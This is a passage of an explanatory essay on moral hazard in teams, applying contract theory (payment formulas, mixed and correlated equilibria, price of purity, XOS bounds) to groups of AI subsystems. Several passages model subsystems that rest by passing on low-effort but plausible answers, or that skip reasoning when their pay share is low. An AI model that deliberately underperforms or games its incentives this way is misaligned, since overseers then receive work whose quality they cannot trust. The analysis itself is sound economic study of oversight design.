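# Moral hazard in teams with hidden effort: randomised and fixed contracts for groups of AI subsystems

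## Paying a team when only the joint result can be seen

Moral hazard arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, and cannot see how hard the agent works. The usual remedy is to tie pay to results, which can work very well with a single agent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper to that year's economics prize, describes the extreme case. An agent who has enough money and does not mind risk pays the principal a fixed fee and keeps everything the project earns, and so has every reason to put in as much effort as is worthwhile.

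Teams are harder to pay well because the principal sees how well the team did but not who did what, and an agent who rests still shares in whatever the others achieve. Economists call this moral hazard in teams. The team may be a sales force, a chain of routers that forward a packet of data, or a group of AI subsystems working on one task. The principal can announce one fixed, public payment rule, or can randomise, for instance by privately telling each agent, at random, whether to work this time. Theorists' answers on how much randomising helps range from almost nothing to a great deal.

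The problem goes back to Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz's 1972 paper *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*. In their example, two men lift heavy cargo into trucks. The day's total load can be weighed, but nobody can tell from the weight how much each man lifted, so each can ease off partly at the other's expense. They proposed a monitor who watches the workers and keeps whatever is left after wages, which gives the monitor a reason to watch well. The theory of hidden effort instead assumes that nobody can watch the workers and that the principal sees only the joint result.

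### The model and the payment formula

Most of the theory uses a model from *Combinatorial agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, 2012). Each of n agents either works, at a cost c, or rests, at no cost. The success function f gives the probability f(S) that the project succeeds when exactly the agents in the set S work. Each additional agent who works raises this probability, but the project has some chance of success even if everyone rests. The principal gains v from a success and nothing from a failure. Everyone knows c, v and f, but the principal can't see who worked.

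Before the agents choose, the principal publicly promises each agent i a payment pᵢ if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. A public payment rule like this, which depends only on the result, is called a fixed contract. The principal cannot fine agents, a restriction economists call limited liability. All parties care only about expected amounts of money, so the principal's profit is f(S) · (v − the sum of the payments).

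How large must pᵢ be for agent i to work, if the other members of S work too? By working, the agent expects pᵢ · f(S) − c. By resting, the agent expects pᵢ · f(S∖i), where S∖i is the same team without agent i. Work is at least as good when

pᵢ · f(S) − c ≥ pᵢ · f(S∖i), that is, when pᵢ ≥ c / Δᵢ, with Δᵢ = f(S) − f(S∖i).

The agent's marginal contribution, Δᵢ, is the amount by which its work raises the probability of success, given what the others do. The smallest payment that will make the agent work is therefore its cost of effort divided by Δᵢ. An agent whose work matters less needs more pay, or it will free ride (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*).

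The principal pays more than the effort costs. Suppose the others alone would succeed with probability 0.3, agent i's work raises this to 0.9, and the work costs 6. The agent's marginal contribution is 0.6, so its payment on success is 6 / 0.6 = 10. Its expected payment is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 3 above the cost. In general the surplus is c · f(S∖i) / Δᵢ. This equals the agent's expected payment if it rests (here 0.3 × 10 = 3), so the principal has to give it at least that much surplus to make it work. A principal who could charge an entry fee would recover the surplus, but limited liability rules the fee out.

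The model carries over to AI subsystems that share a task. The principal is the overseer or designer. Working means spending tokens on reasoning, checking another subsystem's output or making one more tool call, and resting means passing on a low-effort answer that looks plausible. The payment is money if the subsystem belongs to a vendor, and otherwise whatever reward its training has led it to pursue. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an agent that secretly picks both a language model and a token budget, while the principal sees only the quality of the output and pays a share of its value. Below a threshold share, which depends on the price of tokens and the ability of the model, the agent spends no tokens on reasoning. Paying by the token instead rewards the agent for verbosity. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies a team in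 which one language model pays for a query whose answer mostly benefits the next model in line. All of this assumes that the agent responds to its pay. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. Whether today's systems do so has to be tested by experiment.

### Complements and substitutes

Payments under the formula depend on the agents' marginal contributions, which depend on how their efforts combine. Efforts are complements when an agent's work adds more as more of the others work, and substitutes when it adds less. Feldman (2025) defines both formally in *Combinatorial Contract Design*. The success function is supermodular (complements) if, for every team S, every larger team T containing S, and every agent j outside T, j adds at least as much to T as to S. It is submodular (substitutes) if j always adds at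 most as much to T as to S.

Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2010), in *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency*, use two simple projects as the standard cases. In both, each agent has a subtask that is more likely to succeed if the agent works. An AND project succeeds only if every subtask does, as when a packet must pass through a chain of routers. An OR project needs only one subtask to succeed, as when the sender has several separate routes. One of their numerical examples is an OR project with two agents, where effort costs each agent 1 and a subtask succeeds with probability 0.91 if its agent works and 0.09 if it doesn't. The table compares this project with an AND project that has the same agents.

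| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Success if nobody works | 0.172 | 0.008 |
| Success if one agent works | 0.918 | 0.082 |
| Success if both work | 0.992 | 0.828 |
| Marginal contribution of each, if both work | 0.074 | 0.746 |
| Payment to each on success, if both are to work | 13.55 | 1.34 |
| Expected payment to each | 13.44 | 1.11 |

The agents are the same in both columns. In the AND project the principal pays the two workers about a tenth more than their effort costs, while in the OR project each worker receives more than thirteen times the cost of their effort. If an OR agent rests, the project still has a 92 per cent chance of success. Working adds only 7 points, so it takes a very large payment to make the effort worthwhile.

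The high price also affects whom the principal hires. Suppose a success is worth v = 348, as in Babaioff and colleagues' example. A second worker raises the expected value of the project by about 25.7, and the effort costs only 1. A principal who could see effort and pay for it at cost would therefore hire both workers and earn 343.2, which economists call the first best. When effort is hidden, hiring the second worker also raises the first worker's price from 1.34 to 13.55. The expected wage bill then rises by almost exactly the 25.7 that the project gains, so profit is 318.3 with either one worker or two. The gap between this profit and the first best is large because the workers are substitutes, and randomisation might narrow it.

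Many projects are neither AND nor OR. If three agents with the same subtasks decide by majority, one agent's work adds 0.13 to the probability of success when nobody else works, 0.69 when one other works, and 0.13 when both others do. Their efforts are complements up to a majority and substitutes beyond it, so results for pure AND and pure OR projects do not determine what happens in such a team.

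### Teams that divide their own output

In the model so far, the principal is outside the team and keeps what the agents do not get. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) shows why this outsider matters by considering a team without one, such as a partnership, whose members divide the whole output among themselves.

In Holmström's model, agents can choose any amount of effort, rather than only work or rest, and output depends only on their efforts, with no randomness. Agent i chooses effort aᵢ at a cost gᵢ(aᵢ), the team produces x(a₁, …, aₙ), and a sharing rule gives agent i the amount sᵢ(x). The shares always add up to x, a condition called budget balance. Effort is efficient when it maximises output minus total cost. Holmström proved that no budget-balancing sharing rule makes efficient effort an equilibrium in a team of two or more.

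For sharing rules without jumps or kinks the proof takes three lines, which Border (2004) gives in his notes *Moral hazard in teams*:

- Efficiency requires each agent to work until the extra output equals the extra cost: ∂x/∂aᵢ = gᵢ′(aᵢ).
- An agent who looks after its own share works until the extra pay equals the extra cost: sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = gᵢ′(aᵢ).
- Both equations hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, so every agent must receive the whole of any extra output. But the shares add up to x, so their slopes add up to 1, and n slopes of 1 add up to n.

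Border calls this a "fake proof" because it leaves out rules under which pay jumps as output changes. His full argument covers them. Suppose one agent slackens and output falls by a small amount ε. Nobody knows which agent it was, so the rule must cut each agent's pay by enough to have deterred that agent from causing the same fall. At efficient effort, each agent would save effort worth roughly ε by causing it. The cuts for n agents must therefore total about nε, but the team has only ε less to share out. Fines within the team do not help, because other members receive whatever one member loses.

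The loss can be large. Suppose output is the sum of the members' efforts, and an effort of a costs the member a²/2. The efficient effort is then 1 for each member, and a team of ten would produce a net gain of 5. If the ten split the output equally, each receives a tenth of what it adds, so each chooses an effort of 0.1 and the net gain falls to 0.95.

Holmström's remedy is to let the budget go unbalanced, so that the members' pay need not add up to the team's output. The team promises each member a fixed sum if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. With two agents in the same example, efficient output is 2 and efficient effort costs each agent 0.5. A promise of 0.9 each is enough, because an agent who reduces effort at all loses 0.9 and saves at most 0.5. As Rasmusen (1987) explains in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, members who had just seen output fall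 short would all prefer to cancel the agreement and share the output. To make the threat of no pay credible, they therefore sign the output over in advance to an outsider who will insist on keeping it. This outsider is known as the budget breaker, and Holmström saw the role as a reason why firms with outside owners might do better than partnerships. Rasmusen also noted that the budget breaker profits when the team fails, and so may be tempted to make it fail.

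The principal in the basic model is a milder budget breaker, who keeps v minus the payments after a success and owes nothing after a failure. This removes Holmström's obstacle but does not restore the first best. In Holmström's model a shortfall proves that someone shirked, whereas a real project can fail when everyone works and succeed when someone shirks. Because luck affects the result and there are no fines, the principal again has to pay c / Δᵢ.

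### Pure, mixed and correlated equilibrium

Once the principal has announced the payments, the agents are in a game, because each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no agent would gain by changing only its own behaviour. The two-agent OR project shows how the several forms of equilibrium differ. Suppose the principal offers each agent 5 on success. If the other agent rests, working raises an agent's expected pay by 5 × 0.746 = 3.73, well above the cost of 1. If the other agent works, working raises expected pay by only 0.37, so each agent wants to work exactly when the other does not.

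In a pure equilibrium every agent makes a definite choice. At this price there are two pure equilibria, one in which only A works and one in which only B works. The project succeeds with probability 0.918 in both.

In a mixed equilibrium, at least one agent chooses at random whether to work, independently of the others. If each of two agents works with probability 0.81, the other's expected gain from working is 1, which equals the cost of working. Both are then indifferent between working and not working, so they are willing to randomise. The team succeeds with probability 0.941.

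A correlated equilibrium needs someone to coordinate the randomisation. Say the principal draws one of three plans with equal probability: both work, only A works, or only B works. Each agent learns only its own instruction. An agent told to work reckons that the other is equally likely to be working or resting, so working adds 2.05 to its expected pay, and it obeys. An agent told to rest can infer that the other is working, and it obeys too. The principal can raise the probability of the plan in which both work to 0.68 before an agent would disobey, which makes the probability of success 0.968. The instructions must stay secret, because if A found out that B had also been told to work, A would rest.

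Game theorists also use a weaker notion, coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by committing to a single action before it sees its instruction. The two notions coincide when the only actions are work and rest, because an agent that commits to resting changes its behaviour only when it would have been told to work. They can differ when agents have three or more levels of effort.

Payments can also support equilibria that the principal does not want. In the AND project, a payment of 1.34 makes each agent willing to work if the other works. If the other rests, working adds only 0.10 to expected pay, so both resting is also an equilibrium. Babaioff and colleagues let the principal pick the best equilibrium and suggest it to the agents. That assumption is optimistic when agents are complements, and some theorists instead require that full effort be the only equilibrium.

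### Where chance can enter

With a single agent, chance has little to offer. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, lists it among the consequences of his theory that a principal should not add a lottery to the agent's pay once the result is in. A risk-averse agent dislikes the lottery, and the principal could replace it with a smaller certain sum that the agent likes just as well. (He allows an exception for agents whose taste for money and dislike of effort interact.) A risk-neutral agent does not care either way. So if chance helps with a team, the reason has to lie in what the agents believe about one another or in how much the result reveals about each of them. It can enter in four places:

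- The agents randomise. The payments are fixed and public, and the principal sets them so that a mixed equilibrium exists.
- The principal draws secret assignments but keeps the payments fixed, as in the example of correlated equilibrium. With v = 348 and a payment of 5 to each agent, that scheme earns about 327, against 318.3 for the best pure equilibrium.
- The payments themselves depend on the assignments. This is a randomised contract in the full sense. In the OR project, A's work multiplies the probability of success by 5.3 when B rests but only by 1.08 when B works. A principal who knows which plan came up can therefore load A's pay onto successes in which B had the instruction to rest, where a success is good evidence that A worked.
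- Punishment falls at random. After a poor result the team penalises members by lot, which Rasmusen showed can restore efficient effort when the members are risk-averse.

A theorem about one of these schemes may not hold for another. For example, a proof that a principal gains little when agents randomise independently does not establish how much the principal could gain from payments that depend on secret assignments.

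A scheme that raises the principal's profit can also reduce the agents' effort, and with it the project's chance of success. Babaioff and colleagues compare two equilibria of the OR project with v = 348. In the best pure equilibrium with both agents working, the project succeeds with probability 0.992 and profit is 318.3. In a mixed equilibrium where each agent works with probability 0.92, profit rises to 324.3 but the probability of success falls to 0.976. The total gain, which is the principal's profit plus the agents' surplus, falls from 343.2 to 337.7. The principal's extra 6 comes from the agents' surplus, which falls by about 11.5.

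An overseer who cares mainly about getting the right answer should therefore be wary of results stated in terms of profit. In the model, this overseer is a principal with a very large v. Babaioff and colleagues observe that once v is large enough, the best contract has every agent work with certainty, whether or not the principal may use mixed equilibria.

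## Agents who work only some of the time under fixed payments

The simplest way to introduce randomness into a team is to keep the payments fixed and let the agents randomise whether they work. Babaioff and colleagues (2010) asked whether a principal can gain from such a mixed equilibrium. This looks unpromising, since an agent contributes nothing when it isn't working.

### Why it matters that effort is hidden

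Suppose first that the principal can see who works and pays each worker exactly c. If the agents in S work, the profit is v · f(S) − c · |S|, where |S| is the number of workers. When agents randomise, the team that works is random, and the expected profit is an average of the profits from the possible teams. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the principal does at least as well by having the most profitable team work every time.

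This argument fails when effort is hidden, because the price of a team then depends on what its members expect of one another. Let q be the list of probabilities with which the agents work. An agent deciding whether to work has to average its marginal contribution over everything the others might do. Call this average Δᵢ(q). Since an agent randomises only when it is indifferent, its payment must be exactly

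pᵢ = c / Δᵢ(q).

This is the earlier payment formula with the agent's average marginal contribution in place of a known one. When agents' efforts are substitutes, this average is higher if the others sometimes rest than if they always work, so the payment is lower. The principal gives up some effort but pays less for the rest.

### The two-agent OR project in full

In the OR project with v = 348, an agent adds 0.0738 to the probability of success if the other agent works and 0.7462 if the other rests. To have both work every time, the principal must pay each agent 13.55 on success, which leaves a profit of 318.3.

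Now let each agent work with probability 0.92, independently of the other. An agent's average marginal contribution becomes

0.92 × 0.0738 + 0.08 × 0.7462 = 0.0679 + 0.0597 = 0.1276.

The other agent rests only 8 per cent of the time, but those occasions account for nearly half of the average gain in the project's chance of success from an agent's effort. The payment falls by more than two fifths, to 1 / 0.1276 = 7.84. Each subtask now succeeds with probability 0.92 × 0.91 + 0.08 × 0.09 = 0.844, so the project fails with probability 0.156² = 0.024 and succeeds with probability 0.976. Compared with a team that always works, the project's expected value is 5.6 lower and the expected wage bill is 11.6 lower, so profit rises by the difference, to 324.3.

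The table splits that profit according to who happens to work.

| Who works | Probability | Chance of success | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.846 | 0.992 | 329.6 |
| Exactly one | 0.147 | 0.918 | 305.1 |
| Neither | 0.006 | 0.172 | 57.1 |

About 85 per cent of the time, both agents work and the principal pays them 7.84 each. Neither would work for that payment if it knew that the other was working. No pure equilibrium therefore gives the principal the 329.6 in the top row, and the principal can get it most of the time only by accepting the outcomes in the other two rows the rest of the time.

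Mixing can help the principal only if at least two agents mix. If only one agent ever works, its payment depends on the others resting, which they always do, so the payment that makes it willing to work some of the time would also make it willing to work every time. Babaioff and colleagues proved that in any OR project with identical agents, the best contract either is pure or has two or more agents work with the same probability while any others always rest.

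### Whether the team works more or less

Babaioff and colleagues measured the gain by the ratio of the principal's best profit when mixed equilibria are allowed to the best profit from a pure equilibrium. They defined the price of purity as the largest such ratio over all values of v. It is never below 1, because a pure equilibrium is a special case of a mixed one. At v = 348 the ratio is 324.3 / 318.3, a gain of about 1.9 per cent.

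The gain is larger in their other example, where a subtask succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent works and 0.0001 if it rests. Effort again costs 1, and a success is worth 233. Getting one agent to work requires a payment of 1.11 on success, and getting both to work requires 11.11 each. The profit is 208.7 either way. If each agent works with probability 0.92, the payment is 6.46 each and the profit rises to 213.6, a gain of 2.3 per cent. The project then succeeds with probability 0.97, compared with 0.90 when one agent works and 0.99 when both do.

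*Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple version. The project yields 180 if one agent works, 200 if both do and nothing otherwise, and the principal pays each agent a share of the yield. The principal keeps 179 if one agent always works and 180 if both do. If each works with probability 0.9, an agent who works adds 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 180 = 36 on average, so a share of 1/36 is enough to cover its effort cost of 1. The expected yield is then 194.4, and the principal keeps 17/18 of it, or 183.6.

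In all three examples the principal is almost indifferent between one worker and two. This is expected because Babaioff and colleagues proved that the ratio of profits always peaks at a value of v where the principal is indifferent between two pure contracts. It also means the examples can't settle whether mixing makes a team work less, since the mix seems to reduce effort compared with two workers but increase it compared with one.

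Varying v gives a clearer picture. The next table keeps the subtasks of the first example (0.91 and 0.09) and applies the same formulas.

| v | Best pure contract | Success | Profit | Best mix | Success | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | one works | 0.918 | 274.2 | each works with probability 0.91 | 0.973 | 277.5 |
| 348 | both work | 0.992 | 318.3 | each works with probability 0.92 | 0.976 | 324.3 |
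| 700 | both work | 0.992 | 667.4 | each works with probability 0.96 | 0.985 | 669.9 |

When v, the value the principal places on success, is below about 240, the principal does best with a single worker. From about 240 to 348, mixing raises both profit and the chance of success, because the best alternative is one worker and mixing adds part of a second worker's effort. From 348 to about 1,690, mixing raises profit but lowers the chance of success, because the best alternative is two workers. Above that, the principal does best with both working every time. The warning that a more profitable scheme may be less reliable therefore applies only when v is between about 348 and 1,690.

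### Why mixing never helps with complements

In an AND project, the same approach raises the payment and lowers the chance of success. Suppose the same two agents again each work with probability 0.92. An agent adds 0.7462 when the other works but only 0.0738 when the other rests, so its average contribution falls to 0.692. The payment therefore rises from 1.34 to 1.44, while the chance of success falls from 0.828 to 0.713.

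Babaioff and colleagues proved that this happens whenever efforts are complements. Their proof starts from any mixed equilibrium that earns the principal a profit. It takes the set S of agents who work with positive probability and has all of them work every time.

- The project succeeds more often, since each agent's work raises the probability of success.
- No payment goes up. Under the mix, Δᵢ(q) was an average of what agent i adds to various smaller teams drawn from S. With complements, agent i adds at least as much to the whole of S as to any of those smaller teams. Its marginal contribution is therefore at least as large as before, and c / Δᵢ is no larger.

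The principal's chance of success rises while payments stay the same or fall, so profit rises. The price of purity for complements is exactly 1.

Dütting and colleagues proved that when agents either work or rest, the principal cannot do better by coordinating them through secret assignments with the same fixed payments. Their proof takes the set of all agents who are ever assigned to work. Each agent was willing to follow its assignments, so when it worked, its payment times its average marginal contribution at least covered its cost. Its marginal contribution in the full set is at least as large as that average. Each agent will therefore work every time for the same payment, and the principal gains nothing from keeping assignments secret. The argument depends on the payments staying the same whatever the assignments are.

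In some projects, which subtasks succeed determines whether the project succeeds, under a rule where an extra success never does harm (a monotone Boolean function). An AND rule over some or all of the subtasks always produces complements. Babaioff and colleagues showed that for every other rule that depends on the subtasks at all, some choice of success probabilities makes the price of purity greater than 1.023.

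Under any such rule, one can fix the results of all but two subtasks so that the project becomes an OR project, which succeeds if either of the remaining two subtasks does. For example, in a majority vote among three, if the third subtask is sure to succeed, the project needs only one of the other two. In the proof, all the agents except the two responsible for those subtasks have subtasks that are nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to fail, whether or not they work. Paying those agents is pointless, and the last two are in the same situation as the agents in the example with v = 233.

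This example is limited evidence, because its probabilities are chosen so that only two agents in a large team matter. But mixing can also help in less contrived cases. In the three-agent majority vote with the usual subtasks (0.91 and 0.09) and v = 144, the principal earns 118.9 with either two or three agents working. If each of the three works with probability 0.94, the payment is 5.09 each, the project succeeds with probability 0.947 and profit is 121.9, a gain of about 2.6 per cent. Mixing helps here because a third worker adds little once two are working, and is therefore expensive.

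### Will the agents actually mix?

The principal has to weigh gains of 2 or 3 per cent against the instability of mixed equilibria. Babaioff and colleagues concede this weakness and note that a principal with little to gain may prefer to avoid it.

One weakness is that the payment must be exact. If B's behaviour stays the same, A will want to work every time when the principal pays slightly more than 7.84 and rest every time when the principal pays slightly less. A pure equilibrium doesn't require an exact payment, since any payment above 13.55 also keeps both agents at work. A safety margin of 5 per cent would cost the principal about 1.3.

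Small errors in the payments matter less than this suggests, at least in theory. Any equal payment between 1.34 and 13.55 has its own mixed equilibrium. At 8 instead of 7.84, for example, each agent works with probability 0.924 instead of 0.920. The problem is how the agents would get from one equilibrium to the other. A is indifferent between working and not working only if B works with a particular probability, which depends on A's payment. If the principal raises only A's payment, then in the new mixed equilibrium A works as often as before and B works more, even though B's payment is unchanged and gives it no reason to work more.

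Nor does anything draw the agents to the mix in the first place. Each is indifferent between working and resting, so neither loses by departing from 0.92. Suppose that the agents take turns to reconsider, and that each switches whenever switching would raise its expected pay net of effort. Dütting and colleagues use the fact that any fixed contract gives the agents a potential game, which means that a single function tracks every such improvement. When agents either work or rest, the function is

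Φ(S) = f(S) − (the sum of c / pᵢ over the agents in S).

When agent i switches from rest to work, Φ changes by Δᵢ − c / pᵢ, which is positive exactly when the switch benefits the agent. Each switch that benefits the agent making it therefore raises Φ. Because there are only finitely many teams, the agents must eventually stop switching, and they stop at a pure equilibrium. At payments of 7.84, Φ is 0.17 if nobody works, 0.79 if one agent works and 0.74 if both do, so one agent ends up working and the other resting.

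When only one agent works, the principal has still promised 7.84 to both, and profit is 305.1, about 13 less than the best pure contract would have earned. When the agents mix as intended, the principal earns only 6 more than under that contract. If these are the only two outcomes, the agents must mix as intended about 69 per cent of the time for the principal to match the pure contract's profit on average.

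Agents who learn gradually do not settle on the mix either. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) studies a large family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader". An agent using one of these rules tracks how well each action would have done so far and favours the better ones, with a penalty that keeps it from committing too fast. The paper proves that an equilibrium can be stable and attract nearby play under these rules only if it is strict, meaning that every agent has a single best choice. A mixed equilibrium is never strict. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) extends the result to learners with only partial information. In the OR project at 7.84, the two equilibria with one worker are both strict.

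### Language models and mixed equilibria

A further difficulty is that language models may not randomise as the equilibrium requires. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a game in which one player wins more by matching the other's choice and the other wins more by mismatching. Foster then raised one of the matching player's prizes. In equilibrium, this player should still choose each action half the time, and the opponent should adjust, just as B has to adjust to A's pay in the OR project. When the models reasoned before answering, all six favoured the action that could win the larger prize. When that prize was at its highest, they chose this action in at least 95 per cent of their replies, much as human subjects had done in an earlier experiment. In many of the replies that Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly but still settled on one action.

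Foster also gave the models a simpler task, with no opponent, in which they had to choose each of two actions with a stated probability. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, they almost always chose the likelier action. With access to a random number generator, their average error across nine target probabilities fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. The tool helped less in the game itself, because some models mostly did not use it when the prize was large.

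These results are less discouraging than they look for a principal with a team of language models. The principal in the OR project can calculate the right mix, tell each agent to work with probability 0.92, and supply a random number generator. This is close to what Foster recommends when the right distribution is known. The payment leaves each agent indifferent between working and resting, so an agent loses nothing by following the instruction, as long as it expects the other to do the same. Even a slight tendency to follow instructions might then be enough. If the agents round 0.92 up to 1 and always work, the principal earns 329.6. The risk is that an agent focuses on its pay instead, concludes that the other will almost certainly work, and rests every time. Foster's experiment does not show which of these a team would do, because its players were opponents playing for imaginary money.

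### Agreements among the agents

Agents can also disrupt a mixed equilibrium by coordinating. Babaioff and colleagues proved that if two or more agents mix under the best contract, they would all gain by agreeing to work every time. Each is indifferent between working and resting, so it loses nothing by always working, and it gains when the others work more because the project succeeds more often. Under the best pure contract, no group of agents can make an agreement that benefits every member.

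An agreement between the agents to always work also benefits the principal, although the authors treat it as a disadvantage of mixing. The payments stay the same and the project succeeds more often, so profit rises along with the agents' pay. In the OR project, each agent's expected payoff after effort rises from 6.73 under the mix to 6.77 if both always work, and the principal's profit rises from 324.3 to 329.6.

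A principal should welcome such an agreement but should not count on it. An agent who promises to work and then rests expects 7.20, so the gain from cheating is about nine times the gain from cooperating. The agents would need some way to hold each other to the promise. At these payments, they have little reason to agree to do less work. If both rest, each expects only 1.35. If they take turns, with one working and one resting, they average 6.70 each, slightly less than under the mix. Agents who each pursue their own interest and drift to a single worker are therefore a greater risk to the principal than agents who collude.

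### How hard the best contract is to find

The last weakness is that the best mixed contract can be hard to compute. Babaioff and colleagues showed this for a principal who has no formula for f and can only ask, one team at a time, how likely that team is to succeed. The number of questions needed can grow exponentially with the number of agents. In their example, exactly one of the teams containing half the agents almost always succeeds, every other team of that size or smaller almost always fails, and larger teams cost more than the project is worth. With 20 agents there are 184,756 teams of ten, and in the worst case the principal has to ask about nearly all of them.

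The problem can be hard to solve even when the project has a compact description. For a class of simple networks in which each agent controls one link, it is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

Both results also hold for pure contracts, so they give little reason to prefer either kind. Feldman reports that finding the best pure contract is NP-hard even when each agent adds a fixed amount regardless of what the others do, although in that case an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best profit in reasonable time. For substitutes, fast algorithms can guarantee a constant fraction of the best profit but cannot get arbitrarily close to it in general.

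Finding good payments can be hard even for small teams. In *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied agents who can each choose any combination of actions from a long list. When the actions are complements, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit, even with only two agents, unless P = NP. Part of the reason is that the number of payment pairs worth considering can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of actions. With some kinds of substitutes, few pairs are worth considering, but a single pair can allow several equilibria, and it is hard to find the best one.

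For two or three agents who either work or rest, these obstacles disappear, and the calculations in this section need little more than a pocket calculator. If the principal has a full table of f, with one entry for every possible team, it can find the best pure contract by calculating the profit from each team. Babaioff and colleagues left open whether the principal can also find the best mixed contract from this table in polynomial time.

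## The case that fixed contracts are nearly as good

In the examples so far, letting the agents mix raised the principal's profit by 2 or 3 per cent. The case for fixed contracts is that such small gains are typical. When payments depend only on the result, the principal can usually find a pure equilibrium that earns nearly as much as any mixed equilibrium or any scheme of secret assignments. Theorems from 2010 and 2025 come close to proving this for substitutes, and prove it for complements when agents either work or rest.

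Secret assignments do slightly better than mixing in the OR project with v = 348. The best scheme under fixed payments tells both agents to work about 70 per cent of the time and otherwise tells just one of them, chosen at random, to work. It pays each agent 5.20 on success and earns 327.4, which is 2.9 per cent more than the best pure equilibrium (318.3). The best mix earns 324.3. In the example with v = 233, the same calculation gives a gain of 3.5 per cent. At v = 348 no scheme can gain more than 7.8 per cent, because the first best is 343.2.

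### The bounds of 2010

Babaioff and colleagues proved a simple limit on the gain from mixing when the agents are substitutes with the same cost of effort. Let i be the agent most likely to succeed when working alone.

- No agent ever adds more to the project than i adds when everyone else rests. In a mixed equilibrium, every agent who works must therefore receive at least as much on success as i would need to work alone.
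- So if the principal hires only i, it pays no more for each success than it would under the mix.
- The mix cannot succeed more often than the whole team N would if everyone always worked.

The profit from the mix is therefore at most f(N) / f({i}) times the profit from hiring i alone. In the OR project this ratio is 0.992 / 0.918 = 1.08, whatever the value of v. Since f(N) cannot exceed 1, the ratio is at most 1 / f({i}), which can be calculated without knowing the rest of f. If one subsystem alone would get the right answer 80 per cent of the time, mixing can raise profit by at most a quarter. The argument also applies to secret assignments under fixed payments, because an agent who follows its assignments must receive at least its cost divided by its average contribution.

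Babaioff and colleagues derived several bounds on the price of purity, all for agents with equal costs. When the agents' efforts are substitutes, a team of n achieves at most n times what its best member achieves alone, so the price of purity is at most n. They proved the same bound for projects whose success depends only on how many agents work, such as a majority vote among identical agents. For any project with two agents the bound is 2, and it falls to 3/2 if the two are interchangeable.

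The bound is much tighter for OR projects like the first example, where a subtask succeeds with probability δ if its agent works and 1 − δ if the agent rests. With two agents, f(N) / f({i}) is δ(2 − δ) / (1 − δ + δ²). This ratio peaks at 2/√3, just under 1.155, when δ is about 0.73. Adding agents lowers the ratio, so 1.155 is a bound for teams of every size. The price of purity approaches 1 as the team grows, because some subtask will almost certainly succeed even if only one agent works.

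The largest price of purity that Babaioff and colleagues found by simulation for OR projects with identical agents was 1.0233, which is far below a bound of n. They suspected that the bound was too generous and conjectured that "there exists a universal constant C that bounds the POP for any technology". (POP is the price of purity, and a technology is a success function together with the agents' costs.)

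Dütting and colleagues report this as a conjecture about substitutes and say they have settled it. The original sentence is not limited to substitutes, although the 2010 paper assumes equal costs unless it states otherwise. Dütting and colleagues proved the conjecture for substitutes, but they also found projects, neither substitutes nor complements, for which no constant is large enough. Those counterexamples all include some agents whose effort has no cost, so they refute the conjecture for unequal costs but leave it open for equal costs.

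### Two wider kinds of project

Dütting and colleagues describe a contract by each agent's share αᵢ of the project's value, which is the earlier payment pᵢ divided by v. The project's expected value when the agents in S work is f(S), and the principal's profit is (1 − the sum of the shares) · f(S). They assume that f is zero when everyone rests. A project that might succeed even then still fits the model if that chance is credited to an extra agent whose effort is free. Agents may also choose among several actions, whereas the 2010 model allowed only work or rest.

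Their main theorem covers XOS projects, a wider class than substitutes. A project is XOS if its value can be described as if the team had several methods for doing the job. Under each method, every agent who works adds a fixed amount, and the team uses whichever method gives the highest total.

For example, suppose one method produces 2 from A's work, 2 from B's and nothing from C's, while another produces 3 from C's work and nothing from the others'. If only C is working, adding B changes nothing, because the first method would produce only 2. If A and C are both working, adding B raises the total from 3 to 4, because A and B together can now produce 4. B is worth more when A also works, so these agents are not substitutes. Every project with substitutes is XOS, but so are some projects, like this one, in which one agent's work makes another's more valuable.

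A project is subadditive if two groups working together never produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. Every XOS project is subadditive, but some subadditive projects are not XOS, and the theorem fails for those.

### From any equilibrium to a pure one

The theorem applies to any coarse correlated equilibrium of any fixed contract, including mixed equilibria and secret assignments. If the project is XOS, another fixed contract has a pure equilibrium that earns at least a constant fraction of the original equilibrium's profit. The fraction does not depend on the number of agents, their costs or the value of the project. Dütting and colleagues call the result "black-box lifting" because it extends any guarantee that a contract does well against the best pure equilibrium to the best coarse correlated equilibrium, losing at most a constant factor.

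The main step of the proof, the Scaling-for-Existence Lemma, uses only one fact about the original equilibrium, that no agent would gain by deciding in advance never to work. Dütting and colleagues call this dropout stability. It means that agent i's share times what i adds on average is at least i's average cost. The argument for agents who either work or rest goes as follows.

- Divide each agent's average cost by its share. By dropout stability, the answer is at most what the agent adds on average.
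- Add this up over the agents. In an XOS project, the contributions of a team's members never sum to more than the value of the team. To see this, take the method that the team S is using. If i leaves, the others can still use that method, so the team loses at most the amount that the method gives for i's work. Those amounts sum to f(S).
- Now take the potential function from the previous section, Φ(S) = f(S) − (the sum of cᵢ / αᵢ over the agents in S). The first two steps imply that its average over the original equilibrium is at least zero.
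- Multiply every share by some γ greater than 1. The cost terms shrink by a factor of γ, so the average potential is now at least (1 − 1/γ) times the average value of the project.
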